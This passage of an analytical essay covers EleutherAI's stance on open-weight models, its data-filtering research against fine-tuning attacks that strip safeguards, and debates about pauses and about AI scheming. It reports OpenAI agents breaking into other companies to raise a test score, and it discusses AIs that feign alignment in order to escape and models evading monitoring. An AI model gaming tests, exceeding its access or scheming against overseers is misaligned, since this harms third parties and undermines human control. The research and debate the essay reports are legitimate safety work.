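Other respondents were more worried. MIRI (2024) focused on powerful autonomous systems that people might lose control of, and on incautious or malicious users. The marginal risk of losing control is hard to estimate because no AI system has ever taken control from humans. Researchers can count existing cyberattacks, but for loss of control they would have to compare two forecasts. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, wrote that open weights offer only some of the benefits of open-source software. Even a model's developers can't read its weights the way programmers can read source code to repair it.

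In July 2024, NTIA accepted EleutherAI's practical conclusion. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. The report judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also recommended that the government measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones and prepare to act if the danger grew. NTIA admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it.

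Meanwhile, California was considering SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most advanced AI systems. According to *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, it covered systems that cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause or enable critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties.

In August, EleutherAI, Mozilla and Hugging Face sent Wiener a letter, which Mozilla (2024) reproduced. They welcomed CalCompute, the bill's plan for public computing power, but wanted fundamental changes to the rest. They thought the term "reasonable assurance" was too vague and that the bill's definition of open-source AI excluded models released with some restrictions. They also worried that start-ups and academics would soon cross the bill's computing threshold, and that a new state agency would have too much freedom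 to change it.

They objected mainly to holding developers responsible for what others did with a model, including modified versions of it. They compared this to requiring a word processor's developer to promise that nobody would write a ransom note with it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a criminal can write the note just as well by hand, whereas a model that gave essential help with a biological weapon would add far more to the danger. But they were right that the bill would affect open developers most, since a company that keeps its weights private can at least monitor how customers use the model.

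None of EleutherAI's models cost anywhere near $100 million. Its interest was probably indirect, because researchers who study large open models need other companies to keep releasing them.

The legislature passed the bill on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. One opponent celebrated with "We won!" in the newsletter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Newsom's reasons differed from EleutherAI's. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people used them in risky settings. In 2025 he signed a milder law that required large developers to publish their safety plans and revived the idea of CalCompute.

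It is unclear whether EleutherAI responded to the 2025 consultation on the government's AI Action Plan or took part in any consultation in 2026. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses to the 2025 consultation. The short list on EleutherAI's blog includes no submissions to these later consultations, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the 2024 letter and the reply to NTIA.

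### Access and power

EleutherAI's public case rests on three premises:

1. Outsiders can't study AI systems properly without access to them.
2. Secrecy gives a few companies power over the technology.
3. Such a concentration of power is itself a danger.

It concludes that governments should protect open development and help more people take part in it.

The position paper gives a good example of why access matters. The app Lensa, which used Stable Diffusion to turn people's photographs into illustrations, produced sexualised pictures of women. Stable Diffusion's training data was public, so a reporter could search it and find images that made such pictures more likely. Nobody outside the developer could have done this with a closed model. But the reporter needed the data more than the weights, and many companies that release weights keep their data secret.

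As in 2021, a developer could instead give the weights only to vetted researchers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined other ways to achieve the aims of open source. Biderman said that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits, and she didn't think audits by company-approved outsiders were enough. This is a strong objection to access that companies grant voluntarily, but it is weaker if a public body chooses the researchers and the law requires companies to admit them. She doesn't discuss that option in her statement.

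Secrecy is linked to power because training a large model is expensive. Adapting one is cheap, so a small developer can compete if someone else has published a suitable model. The six organisations warned that uniform rules would further concentrate both the development and the understanding of AI.

Even with open weights, a small developer still depends on the company that paid for the original training, and that company may stop publishing. The largest companies can also use everything that others publish, and they have the most computers to run it on. EleutherAI's answer is public funding, which would let universities and nonprofits train large models themselves instead of waiting for a company to release them.

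EleutherAI says less about why concentrated power is dangerous. In its mission statement, it objects mainly on democratic grounds, because people who work for profit would make decisions that affect everyone. Biderman added that companies could widely deploy systems that nobody outside could examine.

MIRI's worry about malicious users suggests why giving more people access to a model might increase the danger, even if each of them is more trustworthy than the companies that already control it. Suppose five companies control a model that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one company misuses it that year is about 5%. If 10,000 people have the model instead, and each is 100 times less likely to misuse it than a company, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

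This calculation assumes that any one user could cause the catastrophe and that others couldn't stop it. It doesn't apply to a model like Pythia, which can't enable a catastrophe. For many ordinary harms, wider access also helps defenders. The argument for distributing power therefore gets weaker as the damage a single user could do increases, and is weakest for models that would let one person kill many others.

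### Releases that nobody can reverse

The most serious objection to open weights is that developers can't recall them. NTIA explained that a website can delete its copy of a model, but people who already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. Users can also train away a model's safeguards and distribute the altered version.

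Biderman's point that closed models have poor safeguards only partly answers this. NTIA agreed that people can get around those safeguards, but a company that discovers the problem can fix its service or cut off the user. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but a malicious user can keep using the old one.

An open model is also valuable partly because nobody can withdraw it. The academics who worked on Baldur lost their research tool because Google controlled it. Researchers who downloaded Pythia can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whatever happens to EleutherAI. A hospital can rely on a downloaded model without worrying that the supplier will change or discontinue it.

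Whether a developer should wait to release a model depends on what it would learn by waiting. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the model a year earlier, *p* the chance that it is seriously dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous, and *c* the chance that another year of private testing would reveal the danger. Waiting is better if *c* × *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. If *p* is 1% and *c* is 50%, waiting is better only if the loss is more than 200 times the benefit.

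EleutherAI's argument about independent study is partly that a company's own staff will miss faults that thousands of outsiders would find, which would make *c* low. But a developer could raise *c* by giving more outsiders private access before release. And if *L* is millions of deaths, even a small chance of discovering the danger in time may justify a long delay. EleutherAI also hopes to reduce the danger through safeguards that remain when users modify a model.

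*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed models. This broadly fits EleutherAI's 2023 proposal to put heavier duties on models above a threshold. But such duties only govern how a developer prepares a release, and it may be right not to release some models at all. In 2021 EleutherAI said it would withhold a model of unprecedented size. Neither Biderman's statement to the Senate forum nor the letter on SB 1047 specifies a size or ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish.

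## EleutherAI's research on making open models safer

A safeguard for an open model has to keep working after the developer no longer controls the model. Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse harmful requests and screen what users type. The screening doesn't apply when someone runs the model on their own computer. The downloaded model still refuses harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples.

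Fine-tuning can quickly undo refusal training because refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Users can also undo safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, according to EleutherAI's blog post about the research, also titled *Deep Ignorance*.

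### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

EleutherAI wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. A model without knowledge of how to make a bomb would give little help to someone trying to build one, even if it never refused a request. Biderman had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the training, and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, led the attacks on the finished models.

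They chose knowledge related to biological weapons, a commonly cited threat for which other researchers had already built a test and a collection of labelled scientific papers. Their filter had two stages:

1. **A list of about 6,000 technical terms.** A language model extracted these from the labelled papers. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data, which settled the matter for about 92% of the main training text.
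2. **A classifier.** This was a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on about 198,000 documents to tell threat-related text from ordinary biology and everything else. It judged the documents that the list had caught.

Even running both stages of the filter on all the training data, more than 400 million documents, added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

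O'Brien and colleagues also tried a simpler "strong filter", which removed everything the list caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase, in which developers use more carefully chosen text. The "weak filter" also used only the list in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5%. Most of the discarded text was probably harmless, since the classifier removed only 0.9% of the main-phase text when set to reject only documents it rated more likely than not to be relevant.

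They then trained several models from scratch, each with the same design as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model used the unfiltered data, and the others differed from it only in their data, so any difference in what they learned came from the filter. Some companies had mentioned filtering their data for safety, but none had published what they removed or how much difference it made.

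The filter resembles what Leahy and Alfour wanted from Cognitive Emulation in that its developers decide beforehand what the model will lack. But the developers still can't explain how the model does everything else.

### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about the biology someone would need to understand before working on a biological weapon. The questions are not dangerous in themselves, so the researchers could be fairly open about their results.

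A model can also score well on the test without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

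| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

EleutherAI described its best results as close to random guessing, which is true when the answers are scored separately but not when the questions are multiple-choice. On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 percentage points above chance and the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above it, so the filter removed about half of the advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which the researchers suspected of distorting another of their results.

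Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, by less than two points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. O'Brien and colleagues warned that removing so much text might still affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from terrorists.

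### How much retraining the filter withstood

To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 labelled papers, which contain the same kind of material as the test questions. The training made two passes through the papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

The best earlier safeguards did much worse than the filter. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when it deals with a forbidden topic. A little fine-tuning brought a model with circuit breaking back to the level of the unfiltered one. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid the protection, while the filtered models learned nothing relevant from those articles.

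Researchers at the University of Oxford also took part. In the university's announcement (2025), Casper said that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim is too strong, since the filtered models did learn from the papers.

EleutherAI claimed only that the models were resistant to tampering, not that they were robust against it, and wrote that it didn't expect the filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone who could run the first hundred steps could probably run several thousand more.

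O'Brien and colleagues thought that an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would also require experts. But they acknowledged that nobody really knew how much effort an attacker would need to make such a collection work.

The filter helps most against people with little money or expertise. A government with its own biologists could get around it, but has less need of an open model. If filtering works at larger scales, it strengthens the weakest part of EleutherAI's 2021 case for release, its answer to the risk from small groups that want a weapon and have no other source of help.

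### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone includes it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

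This matters because many AI systems can now search the web and read what they find. O'Brien and colleagues replied that anyone who could find the right passage with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is fair if the passage is all the person needs, as it was in this test. But someone without training might still benefit from a model that explains several papers and helps them work out why an experiment failed.

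Circuit breaking did protect against this, and a model with both safeguards usually did better than one with either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the relevant text.

The researchers also trained the models on documents containing false biology, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. This didn't help much and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

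Before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, had warned that even testing such safeguards is extremely difficult and can easily make them look more durable than they are. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for longer than any of the ten earlier studies they compared, but accepted that a different attack might work better. EleutherAI published the models and invited others to try attacking them.

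EleutherAI did not publish the documents that the filter had removed, "in an abundance of caution". They came from a public collection of web pages, so withholding them mainly left attackers to do the sorting themselves. Still, EleutherAI had promised not to hide its research, and here it kept part of a dataset private because of possible misuse. Conjecture's infohazard policy would not have required this, because it didn't cover biological weapons.

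### Later work

O'Brien and colleagues published their results at ICLR in 2026, and by then other researchers had taken up the idea. O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* on LessWrong that Anthropic had got similar results from filtering its own training data. A commenter in the same thread worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Someone asked which companies the commenter meant, having seen little about filtering from the developers of open models.

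Anthropic then worked with the consultancy AE Studio on a variation called GRAM. Developers keep the dangerous text in the training data but train the model to store each kind of dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology or cyberattack methods, in a separate module. They can remove these modules before releasing the weights and keep the complete model for users they trust. With filtering, they would have to train two models to do this. AE Studio (2026) said that the stripped model behaved as if it had never learned the information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. This claim comes from a press release promoting the company's own method, so it needs independent testing more than O'Brien's does.

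It is also unclear whether results from small models apply to large ones. O'Brien's team used about 3 × 10²² floating-point operations to train each model, roughly 1/300 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered grants for research on such questions. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asked whether cheap experiments could predict how much a safeguard would weaken, or how much more capable a model would become, if someone spent much more on further training.

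People on different sides of the debate about open models have worked together on these problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) has co-authors from Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit in Berkeley. Another co-author is Dan Hendrycks, who was reportedly an early critic of EleutherAI's open structure.

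EleutherAI also runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI. It lists the accelerator among its programmes for the wider community but doesn't explain its aims there. Judging by the name, the accelerator supports people who want to make open models safer during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. EleutherAI has argued that few academics and nonprofits study pretraining because it costs so much, while companies that can afford it have commercial and legal reasons to keep their methods secret.

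### Misuse and loss of control

Data filtering is meant to prevent **misuse**, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Leahy and ControlAI are more worried about **loss of control**, in which a system acts against people's interests without being told to. Open weights make both harder to address, because a developer can't switch off or repair a downloaded copy. But loss of control can also happen when the weights aren't published, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

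Removing text about viruses does not stop a system from deceiving its users or resisting being switched off. O'Brien and colleagues distinguished between knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, and propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had tried to make models safer by filtering out toxic and harmful text, among other measures. O'Brien's team attacked some of the resulting models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain. They suspected that a model can behave badly without precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

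The same difficulty applies to some of the abilities that would make an uncontrolled system dangerous. A developer can remove most virology and still have a useful general model, but hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming, and persuasion from ordinary writing. A highly capable system might also work out the missing facts or look them up. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far too weak to test this, because they were less capable than other open models of the same size and had not been trained to act as agents.

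Developers could restrict the data much further. In October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked the AI Security Institute why models had to learn from "everything in the world" if a public service needed them only for particular tasks. A model that had learned only about tax forms would probably be easier to control, but it would be a different kind of product from the general models that EleutherAI studies and the leading companies sell.

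O'Brien has also considered using filters against loss of control. He was studying how much of the usual training text discusses AI safety, including researchers' methods for testing and controlling AI systems. A model that had never been trained on text about these methods might be worse at evading them. He also hoped to test whether models misbehave partly because they were trained on so many predictions that AI will misbehave, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. O'Brien has since been building Geodesic Research, a laboratory for safety research that needs a lot of computing power.

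Other researchers have added text about well-behaved AI to the training data instead of removing text. *Exploring the Benefits of Alignment Pretraining*, a research proposal on the funding website Manifund, reports that this makes models safer with little loss of ability, but that the effect can fade when developers train the model further. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further.

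EleutherAI's safety programme also studies deception, flattery of users and models' ability to recognise when someone is testing them. These are closer to the problems that worry Leahy. Researchers with access to the weights can look for such behaviour inside the model as well as in its answers, but preventing it takes further work.

Some critics of open release think no safeguard will be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) titled a section of *AI #179 Part 2*, from July 2026, "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", and argued in the same issue that no law could deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model they liked. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't refute him, since it tested models nowhere near the frontier and expected a determined attacker to succeed. But "nothing can fix this" assumes that a safeguard has to stop everyone. If most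 of the added danger comes from people who couldn't retrain a filtered model, a partial safeguard could still prevent most of the harm.

That reply works less well for loss of control, where one badly modified copy might be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) was neutral on open models but agreed that nobody can permanently align one. It still argued that open models would add only a limited risk of an AI takeover if the big companies learned to control their own systems. The best closed models had been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and it predicted that this would continue. On that view, safety depends more on whether the companies solve alignment first than on any safeguard EleutherAI could build into an open model. It also depends on the companies keeping their lead, which is the concentration of power that EleutherAI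 wants to prevent.

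## Founders and alumni who fit neither side

Leo Gao, EleutherAI's third founder, works at OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies. He went there to do alignment research instead of staying to build open models or joining Leahy and Black at Conjecture. Two people who led research at EleutherAI are also hard to place. Curtis Huebner, its head of alignment, thought AI would very probably end in catastrophe. Nora Belrose, who led its interpretability research, thought some of the main reasons for expecting a catastrophe were mistaken.

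### Leo Gao at OpenAI

In 2021 Gao joked that catastrophe was the default outcome, and in 2022 he helped write the alignment section of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. He has since written that racing to build superintelligence before people know how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Someone who opposed a ban or pause replied that he still supported Gao speaking his mind and that employees of OpenAI and other labs should feel free to discuss such things.

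Gao shares much of Leahy's fear of the AI race but works for OpenAI, one of the companies in it. Alignment researchers there can study models that outsiders can't inspect, and EleutherAI wanted to give everyone that kind of access. But a better-aligned model is usually also more useful, so the research may help OpenAI compete. Gao doesn't explain in his comment how he weighs that risk against the benefits of the research.

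On 28 July 2026, Gao signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by employees of AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Gao talked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and the need to slow down.

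A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development". So Gao wasn't openly defying his employer by signing.

The signature alone is weak evidence of what he thinks governments should forbid. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, shows 1,134 signatories, 533 of whom worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, who are both trying to build more powerful models.

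All the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Leahy was at a campaign group by then and Biderman at a nonprofit, so neither was among them. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement would be a better guide to their views, because it explicitly demanded a prohibition and people from many professions signed it, but it is unclear which of EleutherAI's founders and alumni signed it.

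### Sid Black after Conjecture

Black has published little about AI risk as a sole author. He co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper and Conjecture's critical review of its own work, but not *The Compendium*, so there is no good reason to assume he shares Leahy's belief in prohibition.

He may have since moved to the UK AI Security Institute, though this is unconfirmed. Such a job wouldn't show what he thinks about openness, because the institute's staff have worked with EleutherAI on safeguards for open models.

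### Curtis Huebner's reason to keep trying

Huebner was one of the three people who took over EleutherAI in March 2023. In a podcast interview that July, he gave a very high probability of AI catastrophe. So even after Leahy left, at least one of EleutherAI's leaders thought the danger was great.

A year earlier, Huebner had written about how to live with such a belief. On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published a post saying that humanity was almost certain to fail and should at least try to "die with dignity". Huebner, whose username is AI_WAIFU, rejected this with an expletive. He thought that adopting such a goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. If humanity did survive, he didn't want to look back on having aimed for a dignified death.

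Another reader thought this attitude could lead people to waste their lives, like someone who refuses to stop trying to build a time machine because success would be so valuable, even as the project looks more and more hopeless. Leahy also preferred Yudkowsky's view. In an interview that year, he said he expected to die and expected the work to fail, but thought it was healthier to take some credit for getting closer to success.

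Huebner's comment explains why a pessimist would keep working on alignment, but not why he would do it in public. That depends on whether publishing improves the odds, so a person's overall estimate of the danger doesn't determine their view of openness. Suppose one person thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving AI and another thinks it has a 90% chance. They would have the same reason to do open research if both believed it would add one percentage point to that chance, and the same reason to keep quiet if both believed it would take one away.

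A person's overall estimate of the chance of survival does affect how much they think a policy could improve it. Someone who puts survival at 99.9% can't believe any policy would add a whole percentage point. A pessimist who thinks capable models are spreading too quickly will probably expect a release to make things worse. Huebner's example shows only that a person can be very pessimistic and still have a leading role in an open institute.

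### Belrose's case against a pause

In September 2023, during a week of debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a moratorium on AI research would make catastrophe more likely. She thought people who wanted one had to prove their case, because governments don't pause most new technologies. Her argument depends on five main premises:

1. Researchers make AI safe by observing its behaviour and correcting it, so they need access to the most capable models.
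2. Almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which would leave no time for correction.
3. Without a pause, those abilities will probably grow gradually.
4. Developers can inspect and change everything inside a neural network, which gives them powerful means of shaping its behaviour.
5. Any pause that governments would realistically adopt would leave out some countries and allow computer hardware to go on improving.

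The first premise also appears in EleutherAI's case for GPT-NeoX-20B. Belrose supported it by arguing that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they produced theory that turned out to be of little use. She thought a pause would confine them to GPT-4, which developers could hardly align any better. Users could still trick it into giving harmful answers, but she argued that a person can also be fooled while sincerely trying to help.

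Belrose's comparison with the years before GPT-3 is weaker than she suggests. Researchers limited to GPT-4 would still have had a far more general system to study than anything available in 2019, and they hadn't come close to understanding it. She also thought alignment research had made great progress, a more optimistic view than that of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, which had described the field as far behind capabilities research.

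She agreed with Leahy on the second premise, that sudden jumps are dangerous, but he expected them to happen anyway, while she thought a pause would cause them. She argued that each improvement takes much more computing power than the last, and that abilities which seem to appear suddenly grow smoothly when researchers choose better measures. In her view, this gradual progress would let developers use one generation of well-tested AI to help align the next.

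The fourth premise is Belrose's "white box" argument. During training, a computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's performance, then adjusts all the weights to improve it. Nobody can do this to a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Belrose thought training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan doesn't improve the model's rating.

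Readers replied that seeing every number in a network isn't the same as understanding what the numbers mean. One thought existing interpretability methods couldn't reliably distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that would behave well only in conditions like its training. Another objection was that training merely teaches an AI to play a nicer character without adopting the character's goals. Belrose answered that internalising a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, and that researchers already know a fair amount about how networks behave there.

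This makes part of the dispute testable, and later evidence is mixed at best. Her argument applies only to bad behaviour that doesn't improve a model's score. In 2026 Christiano described the problem of cheating that does improve it. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies to try to score higher, and training can reinforce such behaviour unless the test's designers notice it.

The white box argument also gives outside researchers a reason to want open models, since only people with the weights can inspect and adjust them. Belrose didn't draw this conclusion in the essay, which is about pauses and doesn't discuss whether developers should publish their models.

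### What would happen when a pause ended

In her fifth premise, Belrose explained how a pause could cause the sudden jump she feared. The amount of computing power that the same money could buy had doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of that extra power at once when the pause ended.

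The effect depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the same rate, hardware improves by only about 15% in six months, so this part of her argument has little force against the March 2023 letter. It has much more force against *A Narrow Path*, which proposes 20 years without superintelligence. Ending the restrictions gradually would help, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage it, because by then the public would be fighting over the pause for political reasons.

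She also expected that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries that hadn't, perhaps remotely, or work illegally on rented foreign computers. Governments that had paused would come under pressure to resume quickly as other countries caught up. Safety researchers might need official permission for experiments that could also make AI more capable. She thought countries might even go to war over data centres.

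Supporters of a pause didn't accept that it had to be partial. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, part of the same debate, Bensinger (2023) wanted "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations". Another critic described a pause as a stop-gap that would give governments time to agree on stronger international rules. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap wouldn't make it lead to a worldwide agreement, and that its supporters also had to consider what would happen if no agreement followed.

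She later clarified that she would oppose even a worldwide pause. She thought the institutions needed to enforce one would create too great a risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe. Showing that an international agreement is possible therefore wouldn't be enough to answer her objection.

They can answer that enforcement needn't require a world government. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without one, as Leahy pointed out to Canadian MPs. Moratoriums don't always become permanent either. Researchers voluntarily halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them. But a ban on superintelligence would probably need closer inspection than a short voluntary halt, and for much longer. Belrose's worry is therefore reasonable, though she gives it only a few sentences in her essay and refers readers to other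 writers for the full argument.

### The argument about counting schemers

A few months later, Belrose and another researcher, Quintin Pope, criticised a common reason for expecting advanced AI to turn against people. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discussed **scheming**, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to escape and gain power. They took their target from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic. It runs roughly as follows:

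1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well, because good behaviour helps it get what it wants later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to answer the rest. Nearly all of these get most of the remaining problems wrong, yet networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

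Networks can fail in this way. Other researchers deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Their weights were quite similar to those of networks that did well on new data, but ordinary training didn't produce networks like them. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting the possible outcomes doesn't show which one training will produce.

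They blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat all of them as equally likely. Its results depend on how people divide up the outcomes. A die has a one-in-six chance of landing on each face, but someone who treated every orientation in space as equally likely would expect it to come to rest on a corner fairly often.

They also doubted that an AI has a separate part that could contain almost any goal. They thought an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. If so, it makes little sense to imagine training as picking a goal at random from a long list. They put the chance that scheming would emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

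### How defenders of the argument replied

Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, whom Conjecture had once considered for its panel of trusted outsiders, defended a corrected version of the argument in the comments. In their version, simpler possibilities count for more because more settings of a network's weights can produce them. For example, in a tiny network with 20 on/off switches, a rule that requires particular positions for only 10 of them can be produced by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, because the other 10 can be in any position. Only one setting produces a rule that requires particular positions for all 20. This way of counting implies that a network is likely to learn a simple rule for addition instead of memorising answers.

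The corrected argument therefore avoids the objection about arithmetic, but its defenders have to argue that the goals people want an AI to have are a small part of the total even when simpler goals count for more. One reply, apparently by the researcher Steven Byrnes, pointed out another difference between the two cases. A network that has only memorised its answers fails on new problems, but a capable schemer gets those right too, so good test results don't rule out scheming. He acknowledged that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thought this might be only very weak evidence against scheming.

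One reader, still unconvinced, asked what the counting added if simplicity was what mattered. The reader cited a video game experiment in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those games, yet the AI learned the intended one. This is encouraging, though the AI was far too simple to deceive anyone.

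Another reader thought Belrose and Pope had the history backwards. The reader argued that networks avoid memorising their data partly because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it, so the success of those methods doesn't show that expecting the problem was a mistake. Researchers could also fail many times before they found those methods, but they might not get a second attempt with a scheming AI powerful enough to escape.

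The dispute was still going on in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* restated the counting argument with an explicit condition. It argued that most possible goals are incompatible with human survival, so people should expect an AI to have such a goal unless they have good reason to think that training strongly favours compatible ones. Belrose and Pope think the way networks generalise gives them such a reason. Their critics think evidence from ordinary tasks reveals little about an AI that knows it is being trained.

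Belrose and Pope showed that simply counting possible goals is a poor argument for expecting scheming, but their 0.1% estimate of its likelihood needs separate support. They offered some positive evidence, such as networks' tendency to change their behaviour gradually as conditions change, but only briefly. The "doom" in their title also covers more than they discussed, because an AI could do great harm by chasing a high score or obeying a malicious user, without any long-term plan of its own.

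### Danger and openness side by side

The table also includes Leahy, Biderman and Gabriel Alfour for comparison. Alfour co-founded Conjecture and advises ControlAI. When a Clearer Thinking interviewer asked him whether AI would ruin everything, he said "the most likely answer is yes, unfortunately". A blank cell means the person has made no known statement on the question.

| Person | View of the danger | View of openness |
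|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Racing to superintelligence before it is safe "seems really bad"; signed a call to prepare for a slowdown (July 2026) | Releasing GPT-NeoX-20B should help alignment more than capabilities (February 2022, with co-authors) |
| Sid Black | AI whose goals conflict with human values would cause catastrophic damage (February 2022, with co-authors) | Release GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022); keep Conjecture's models private by default (April 2022) |
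| Curtis Huebner | Very high probability of doom (July 2023) | |
| Nora Belrose | Sudden jumps are the main danger, and a pause makes them likelier (September 2023); chance of scheming perhaps 0.1% or less (2024) | |
| Gabriel Alfour | AI will most likely ruin everything | Keep Conjecture's models private by default (April 2022) |
| Connor Leahy | Superintelligence could cause human extinction (December 2025) | EleutherAI's releases were reasonable, but Conjecture's models should be private by default (April 2022) |
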